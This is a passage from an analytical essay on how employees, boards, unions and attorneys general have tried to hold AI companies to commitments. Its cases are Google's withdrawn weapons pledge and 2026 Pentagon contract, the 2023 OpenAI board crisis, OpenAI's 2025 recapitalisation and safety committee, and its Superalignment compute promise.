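- The groups accept or reject the agreement as a whole, and compare it with having no agreement.
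- Different kinds of power, such as votes, money and the ability to strike, can be converted into a common measure, so that it makes sense to speak of a majority.
- The groups at home do not bargain directly with groups on the other side. Putnam calls this a considerable simplification.
- The groups judge a proposal without considering how much more the other side might concede.
- Coalition partners can find out what a minister is doing early enough to respond.
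- A partner that leaves can impose a serious loss on those who stay, and all of them know it.
- The partners cannot easily expel or replace one another, and they expect to deal with one another again.

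## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2018 to 2026

Google's employees have no formal part in approving its contracts, but in 2018 they stopped one. In Putnam's terms, they refused to ratify it. Google's leaders responded to the employees' objection by publicly promising not to build AI for weapons. The leaders withdrew that promise in February 2025, when employees had much less power to stop them.

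### Project Maven and the 2018 revolt

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones, partly to help the military find targets. In April 2018 Google employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to end the company's part in it. More than 4,000 signed, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Some also resigned, though it is unclear how many. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported dozens of resignations in May, while Gizmodo, which broke that story, had counted about a dozen. Around the start of June Google said that it would not renew the contract, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018), which was slightly less than the cancellation the employees had asked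 for.

The employees could credibly threaten to resign, because few people could do their jobs and rival employers wanted them. The dispute also embarrassed a company that depends on the goodwill of consumers and recruits, which gave them further leverage. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher later said that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and that it consisted of pointing out the problem and making a controversial project too much trouble to continue.

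Giving up Maven cost Google little money. Press reports at the time valued the contract at roughly $9 million, although some managers hoped for much more. The employees may also have had allies near the top of the company, as the foreign governments at Bonn did. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) told customers that her division had worked closely with the company's leading AI researchers on the new rules. Jeff Dean, one of the most admired of these researchers, signed a public pledge that year never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

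### What the promise covered

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They set seven objectives and listed four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy": weapons and other technologies with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights; and technologies likely to cause overall harm. In the last case, Google would still proceed with a risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

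The weapons clause was narrower than a ban on military work. In the same post, Pichai said Google would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A missile guidance system would clearly have broken the promise. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage is a harder case, because its output may lead to an air strike but its makers can say its principal purpose is observation. The clause might therefore have allowed the contract that provoked it. The clause is even harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no principal purpose of this kind.

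Greene made a broader promise that Google Cloud would not support the use of AI for weaponised systems, and accepted that it would lose some government contracts. Later in 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited the principles and also said that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

The employees won no vote on future contracts and no say in amendments to the pledge. The pledge was not part of any contract with them, and no outside body could rule on whether a project broke it. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern the company's decisions, but he also expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The employees could therefore defend the pledge only by organising a second revolt.

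Employee protest at Google became harder. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven in 2018, as saying that the company responded by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She probably knows some of this at second hand, since she had left by then. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI and closed it a week later after objections to some of its members, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). In 2024 Google fired American employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS).

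### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had asked for firmer guarantees when they sold the company to Google in 2014. They obtained a condition that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, described as "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist who campaigned inside the company against its military work, quotes the remark in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026).

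The sale also came with an ethics board, whose members Google and DeepMind did not name. In 2019 *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported that a legal agreement would give this board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most intellectual tasks) that DeepMind built. This threshold commitment would require nothing of Google until such a system existed. Schuett and his co-authors observe that ethics boards usually cannot force a company's directors to do anything, so their influence depends on whether the directors are willing to listen.

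DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. According to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, they wanted a structure like those used by non-profit organisations, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and Hassabis told his staff that spring. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

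DeepMind had the most leverage over Google before its sale in 2014, when it could have refused to sell or sold to someone else, and Google made its promises then. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind's shares and research and paid its bills. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. DeepMind could not leave as an organisation, and researchers who left individually would have had to leave behind their models and computers.

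A joint resignation by DeepMind's founders would still have hurt Google badly, since many researchers had joined because of them. Starting again was possible, as Dario Amodei's group left OpenAI at about this time and found investors. But the founders wanted to influence what happened to the technology they had already built, and resigning would have ended any influence they had. Google also did not need an agreement, because it would keep full ownership if the talks failed. DeepMind therefore needed a way to make Google worse off than it was under the existing arrangement, and apparently did not find one in seven years.

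Hassabis concluded from this that he should build trust with Google's leaders and take part in their decisions on safety questions. He told his biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, meaning ones that would work whoever was in charge. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) replies that an executive involved in the decision faces the same crisis with worse incentives, including shares in the company and friendships with colleagues. Hassabis is probably right that a weak board adds little, but his alternative depends on one person's standing with the chief executive and on what that person is prepared to risk.

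In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. It put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit and assigned the unit to build its Gemini models. This raised his standing and his value to Google, but it also made the 2014 condition harder to apply, because the technology that "came out of DeepMind" was now Google's main AI product, sold through Google Cloud.

### The promise disappears

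On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced a new version of the AI Principles, which had no list of applications that Google would not pursue. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. They also said that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles still called for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Google would now weigh benefits against risks for weapons, as it already did for technologies that might cause overall harm.

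Hassabis maintained in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". This is defensible if the principle was always to do more good than harm. But an outsider could compare a contract with the old clause and judge whether Google had broken its word, whereas under the new version the answer depends on how Google's own reviewers estimate the benefits. Turner also points out that the argument about democracies does not fully justify removing the limits. A company could help a democratic government with most things and still refuse to work on autonomous weapons.

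Google changed the principles first, so it never had to break them. This was still voluntary defection in Putnam's sense, because Google's leaders could have kept the promise and chose not to. Employees' responses did not force the leaders to reconsider. Business Insider reported that employees complained on internal message boards, and in April the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to unionise.

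### The classified contract of 2026

Google won Pentagon contracts for AI and cloud services in 2025. In March 2026 it announced that it would supply AI agents for unclassified military work, according to People Matters' *Around 600 Google employees ask CEO Sundar Pichai to stop AI work*. By then the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, and it had punished Anthropic for refusing.

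Some Pentagon officials hesitated to work with Google because of Maven. The New York Times reported in March, in passages that Turner reproduces, that they worried the company might agree to terms and then back out, as it had in 2018. This would be involuntary defection, in which employees force Google's leaders to break an agreement they meant to keep. The earlier revolt had made Google seem a less reliable supplier, which gave its leaders a reason to show that employees could not force them to back out again.

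Turner thought that Google could easily survive losing a hundred engineers but could not survive losing a few stars, or perhaps even Dean alone, who was by then its chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. He and some friends gathered about 250 signatures from research staff on a petition asking Dean to act. Dean publicly broke with Google's silence by signing a court brief in support of Anthropic, and in March he met Turner for lunch.

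Turner brought a 25-page proposal for binding limits. A seven-person review body would advise on contracts, with two seats reserved for Google Cloud. The chief scientist would choose the members, and the body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it but would have to disclose this to all AI employees in an annual report. They could dissolve it, but only after giving notice and disclosing any findings they had not acted on. Turner included clauses he expected to trade away, such as a right to take disputes to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

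The proposed review body would have had no veto, and its main power would have been to make ignoring its advice embarrassing. Dean did not take up the idea of leading it. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who asked two senior policy officials to evaluate it. Their junior staff seemed enthusiastic but expected a reply to take months. Turner says that the senior officials never gave him an assessment, and that other managers assured him Google would not sign the kind of deal he feared.

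On 27 April, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*. The employees argued that Google would be unable to see how the military used its models on classified networks, so refusing the work was the only reliable safeguard. News that Google had signed came out the same day. Turner learned of it late that night from a group chat.

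The contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but includes a statement that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this statement puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they prevent a lawful use the government wants. He said OpenAI's contract seemed to contain at least some guarantee on surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

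Google's management answered in an internal memo that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, said managers had encouraged staff to trust the leadership. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reports that Google has since said it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles, offers employees channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation. Its internal review may still have some effect. Turner, who has little reason to favor the company, notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But reviewers cannot stop individual uses on a classified network if nobody tells them about those uses.

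### Why the second revolt failed

The letter eventually reached about a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as the 2018 letter against Maven, and many employees had never heard of the contract. Layoffs had made jobs in the industry less secure, so resigning was riskier. Google's leaders could also argue that OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, and that the government might retaliate against a company that refused. All this made it riskier for Google to give in to the employees and safer to ignore them. The employees were also at a disadvantage because most of them learned of the 2026 deal after Google had signed it, whereas in 2018 they only had to persuade the company not to renew a contract they knew about.

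Nobody has disproved Turner's theory about stars, because it is unclear whether any of them threatened to leave. Turner infers that Dean did not, since the contract contains no binding limits, but this is a guess, as Dean might have made the threat and lost. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and that news of Dean's departure broke minutes later. Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's exit to the Pentagon. The exit does expose a weakness in Turner's proposal, which relied on the chief scientist to appoint an independent-minded review body.

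Other employees left one at a time. *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* (Collins, 2026) reports that Turner resigned in June and that a Google director left over the military contracts in the same period. Liguori followed in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had already stopped work on her own the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday. She later said that employees should have gone on strike. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, resigned the same month and told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon uses its AI. Each departure drew publicity but left one fewer critic inside the company.

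### The attempt to win a contract

Employees at DeepMind in London have been seeking union recognition, which the 2018 protesters lacked. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them there. The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted were in favour, but it had not polled the rest of the staff. The organisers want Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

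Google replied that it valued constructive dialogue. Meetings followed, but a union official complained that management had treated the meetings as a box-ticking exercise. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's reporting, *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). Google said that it had acted in good faith throughout. That month it also gave a different union, Prospect, access to about 7,000 of its other British employees, to comply, it said, with a new employment law, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*.

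The vote had not yet been held at the start of December. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says the unions would represent 1,200 staff, somewhat more than earlier estimates of 1,000. Winning would give the unions a legal right to bargain that does not depend on how staff feel in a particular year. But when the committee imposes recognition on a British employer, that right covers only pay, hours and holidays, so the unions could bargain over weapons only if Google agreed.

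## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 and the board's powers since

Unlike the Google employees and DeepMind founders who tried to hold a company to its promises, OpenAI's directors had legal power over theirs. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back in the job, and three of the four who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

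### A board that answered to no shareholders

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and give employees a share in its value, but the non-profit's board kept legal control of both. OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on new directors, whom the existing directors chose.

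Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors who neglect their interests, but OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. As TIME explained in 2024, they had no duty to increase profits. Altman had helped design this arrangement. A simple majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was failing the mission.

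Much of what outsiders know about how the board used this power comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. He sued Altman and the company, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose, and most of the participants testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to withstand pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

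The other directors in November 2023 were Altman himself; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Three others had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn evidence of October 2025. He said it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Even then he needed the vote of every director except Altman and Brockman.

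### The five days

The board announced the dismissal on a Friday, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They wanted him to stay as president, but he resigned that day. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) records that, by Brockman's account, she was the only member of the management team who had known in advance. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

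By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and the press reported that the board was willing to discuss it. Altman later told the court that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", according to the Daily Journal. The talks failed, and on Sunday the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Murati returned to her old post. While Altman was out of office, he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

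That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly when Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner publicly disputed his account, and Marketing AI Institute quotes her as denying that she had arranged the call with Anthropic or that the other directors favoured a merger. Both agree that the call took place, so the directors considered at least one way of running OpenAI without its old leadership.

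On Monday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. The same day OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured the employees that there were jobs for all of them. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, while later press reports had more than 700 from about 770, so over 90% signed on either count. Murati's name was first on the list. Sutskever also signed, and The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he expressed regret for his part in the dismissal and voted to reinstate Altman.

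Many of those who signed were about to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman also accepted an outside investigation. The employees had named Taylor in their letter as one of two directors they wanted, but the outgoing board kept one of its members on the new board and denied Altman immediate control of it. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

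### What the directors' reasons were

Sutskever set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo that the independent directors had requested. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and he testified that he thought dismissal was the right response. He sent the memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". A second memo criticised Brockman.

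McCauley's testimony broadly matches the memo. She described lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior managers, and said the directors had "real doubts" that they could believe what Altman told them. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite. Toner had made more specific charges in an interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* adds her claims that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes.

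These witnesses agree that the directors had stopped trusting Altman, but whether he had deceived them is disputed. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings". He also doubted that concerns about his candour were the board's only reason for dismissing him. Nadella, who was not at the board's discussions, suspected jealousy.

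The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left a previous job, which she had heard from another executive, without checking it with anyone. He also relied on her account of what Altman had told her about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model announced in November 2023, needed a safety review. He did not ask the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and admitted he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

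Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance they had hired, to assume a stronger version of events, in which Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a reasonable view of a director's duty, but Sutskever's evidence does not establish the facts the lawyers asked Schizer to assume.

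In October 2023 Toner published an article that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported removing her. Toner says that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. If she is right, his conduct confirmed the concern about his honesty but also gave her a personal reason to act against him, and the two motives are hard to separate.

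The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but outsiders could not check the summary against the evidence.

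The dismissal was therefore only indirectly about safety, though people often misremember it as a vote to stop a dangerous model. The directors could judge OpenAI's safety decisions only from what its managers told them, and they no longer believed Altman, the most important manager. McCauley said they were worried about whether the non-profit's oversight meant anything at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

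### Why a valid vote did not settle the matter

No court overturned the vote, and WilmerHale agreed that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman. But the directors needed employees to keep the company running and Microsoft to keep supplying computing power. In Putnam's terms, the dismissal required informal ratification from both, though neither had a vote, and both refused.

OpenAI's employees had a better alternative than DeepMind's staff, who would have had to leave their models behind. Microsoft ran the data centres that OpenAI used, and Nadella said publicly at the time that Microsoft had rights to enough of OpenAI's technology to continue the work alone. OpenAI's staff could therefore move to Microsoft together and resume much the same research. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29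 billion to bring over Altman and others.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. McCauley had testified that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, according to People Matters. Nadella told the court that he had feared a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or starting their own company, according to Courthouse News. The offer to hire them would have strengthened the employees' position whatever Nadella intended.

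Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at OpenAI also took away the directors' best threat, which was to let the company collapse. When OpenAI's executives told the board at a meeting that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, and many employees were appalled, but the remark makes sense as a bargaining position. A board that owes nothing to shareholders can tolerate a collapse that would ruin everyone else, so it can hold out for longer. After the offer, a collapse would have moved the technology to a company controlled by ordinary shareholders, with no non-profit above it, instead of stopping or slowing the technology. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to serve the mission, according to California Insider.

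Most employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. Suppose an engineer has equity that she could sell for $2 million, and thinks the sale has a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returns and a 20% chance if he doesn't. His return is then worth $1.4 million to her on average, whatever she thinks of his honesty. Signing the letter also became safer as more people signed it, because the board could hardly dismiss them all. Anyone who refused might end up in an empty company, or working for Altman after not supporting his return.

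The signatures may still have been sincere. The employees had seen almost none of the evidence, and the board had given them one vague sentence about candour. Some surely believed that OpenAI's survival was good for the mission. But the number of signatures doesn't show how many would have backed Altman if their savings and colleagues had not depended on it. Sutskever, who worked with them every day, had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

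The directors also faced pressure. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that Toner accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her. By her account, the lawyer argued that the directors had to resign because they would breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart. She replied that their duty was to the non-profit's mission. The board's unusual legal freedom was thus in dispute just when it was supposed to protect the directors.

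### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

The same events can also be read as a case where the structure worked but the directors used it badly. Sutskever's evidence supports this reading. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named several people as possible witnesses, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about contacting them. Nadella asked directors for their reasons, could not get a clear answer, and called the affair "amateur city".

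The board's failure to secure Murati's support especially weakened its position. She had supplied most of the evidence and agreed to serve as interim CEO, yet within three days she was calling for the directors to resign. A public statement from her would have given the board a known successor and a witness the staff trusted. The directors could have briefed Microsoft privately, obtained signed statements from other executives, and published one or two examples of what Altman had done. Waiting for the share sale to close would also have helped, because employees who had already sold their shares would have had less to lose.

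Almost all of these steps would have required telling more people, any of whom might have told Altman. The directors' majority was also fragile, because the vote would have been three against three if Toner had left the board and one ally of Altman had joined it. A slower process might have produced a better case but lost the majority needed to act on it. A better explanation would not have changed what Microsoft had invested or what the employees' shares were worth.

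Better preparation would still probably have improved the board's chances, perhaps by a lot. The directors needed only a few senior researchers and managers to stay and a supplier willing to wait a few weeks, so they did not have to convince 700 people. But winning over even those few meant building a coalition, which the directors had apparently thought unnecessary because they had the votes. A refusal to release a profitable model would have been harder still to carry through, because even an entirely honest chief executive might have opposed it.

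### The recapitalisation of October 2025

The non-profit still controlled OpenAI after the crisis, but investors disliked this structure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into an independent company in which the non-profit would own shares but which it would not control. SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, could reduce a promised investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

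The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could in effect veto the plan, because they supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. Unlike OpenAI's employees and investors, they had no stake in its share price. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said that the non-profit would keep control after all.

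OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and a warrant for additional shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

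| | November 2023 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling body | The non-profit's board | The board of the same non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares without a cap |
| Who appoints the business's directors | The non-profit's board had direct control | The Foundation, which can also remove them |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The non-profit's board | OpenAI Group's board, whose members the Foundation can replace |
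| Directors' duty | The mission | A balance of interests, but the mission alone on safety and security |
| Power to halt a release | The non-profit's board, with no separate safety committee | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Outside supervision | General law on charities | The same law and specific undertakings to two attorneys general |

The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on how many shares it owns. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer put the Foundation's stake at $200 billion, about 23% of the $852 billion valuation reported by KTVU's *Live updates*. That percentage falls whenever OpenAI issues shares to new investors, but the Foundation could still appoint the directors with a much smaller stake.

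The Foundation could therefore formally repeat the events of 2023 by replacing OpenAI Group's directors with people willing to dismiss the chief executive, but the two boards consist largely of the same people. When the recapitalisation took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. According to ABC7 News, Taylor chaired both boards at the time of the trial. This overlap keeps the Foundation well informed but leaves it with few directors who could take a detached view of the company.

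### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation in return for written terms. Delaware's set them out in a statement of no objection, and California's in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The terms that bear most directly on safety are these:

- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, together with the power to remove them.
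- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, though he may attend that board's meetings and see the information it receives.
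- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on OpenAI Group's board.
- OpenAI must give notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The rule about directors' duties is stricter than the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and Brian Israel, then its general counsel, told TIME that this legal form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate" to put its mission first. He knew of no way for the public to sue a board that did too little for its mission. OpenAI's undertakings partly fill this gap by giving two officials specific terms to enforce.

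Like the third person in Schelling's house example, the attorneys general can enforce a commitment but can also cancel it. Attorneys general change with elections, and OpenAI can ask a successor for easier terms. They also have to find out about a breach before they can act on it. An office that supervises thousands of charities can easily notice a change in the rules for appointing directors, but will struggle to tell whether a board considered revenue when it approved a model.

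### The Safety and Security Committee's legal powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when it became an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee then had the authority to delay a release. Under the 2025 terms, it can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

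The power to delay a launch is easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. In 2023 the board's main response to managers it distrusted threatened everyone's shares and the company's survival. A month's delay leaves Altman in office, the employees in their jobs and Microsoft with its contracts. Few engineers would resign over it, and they would be less likely to resign together. The committee can also order a smaller remedy, such as another round of tests, before it stops a launch.

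However, a launch may still go ahead if the committee learns of a problem late or cannot decide. Its members depend on the company's staff for test results, much as the old board depended on Altman, and Kolter's right to attend board meetings only partly solves this. When the committee became independent, every member except Kolter also sat on the board that ran the business. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the directors appointed after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors.

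A long halt would also repeat the conflict of 2023 on a larger scale. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth about ten times as much as in 2023, and a cancelled share sale or missed launch would cost correspondingly more. Sutskever estimated that his stake was worth around $7 billion. The legal terms give the committee better grounds for resisting pressure than the old board had, but they do not give employees or investors anything to gain from supporting it.

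### OpenAI's defence and Toner's reply

Altman defended the new structure in court by pointing to what the non-profit now owns. He called it one of the largest non-profits in the world and said it has a role in protecting the technology (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). OpenAI's lawyer asked Schizer whether the non-profit lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer answered that a board doing its job could have obtained more. He said the non-profit had given up valuable rights in Microsoft's 2023 investment and in the recapitalisation without properly assessing what it received in return.

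The Foundation's wealth is good evidence that it can pay for research and charity. It is weaker evidence that the Foundation can restrain the business, because almost all of that wealth is in shares that lose value if a major launch fails. Nadella acknowledged under cross-examination that he knew of no full-time employees at the non-profit before March 2026, according to GeekWire. A body without its own staff has to get most of its information from the company it supervises.

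Musk had asked the court to reverse the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, which left the new structure in place. The court did not have to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

In a November 2026 interview described in Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), Toner said that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She added that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, "we're in pretty bad shape", and argued for different structures in which more people take part. In a 2024 article for The Economist, she and McCauley wrote that self-regulation by AI companies would prove unenforceable under the pressure of profit,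 and that governments would have to take an active role.

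## OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research and the fate of its safety teams

Safety researchers at an AI company need a steady supply of computing power, whoever sits on the board. In July 2023, four months before its directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a new safety team called Superalignment and promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem the team would study. Sutskever, who later voted to dismiss Altman, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and the team would attempt this for systems much smarter than any human. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale, which would take a lot of computing power.

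### What OpenAI promised

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike wrote that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. Leike called this "not a small amount" on Twitter, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The announcement also invited machine-learning experts to apply for jobs, so the promise could help OpenAI recruit before the company had provided any of the computing power.

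"Secured to date" might mean the chips OpenAI was already using in July 2023, or it might also include machines that suppliers had agreed to deliver later. Either way, the amount would not grow when OpenAI bought more computing power. The South China Morning Post, however, reported that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include future purchases.

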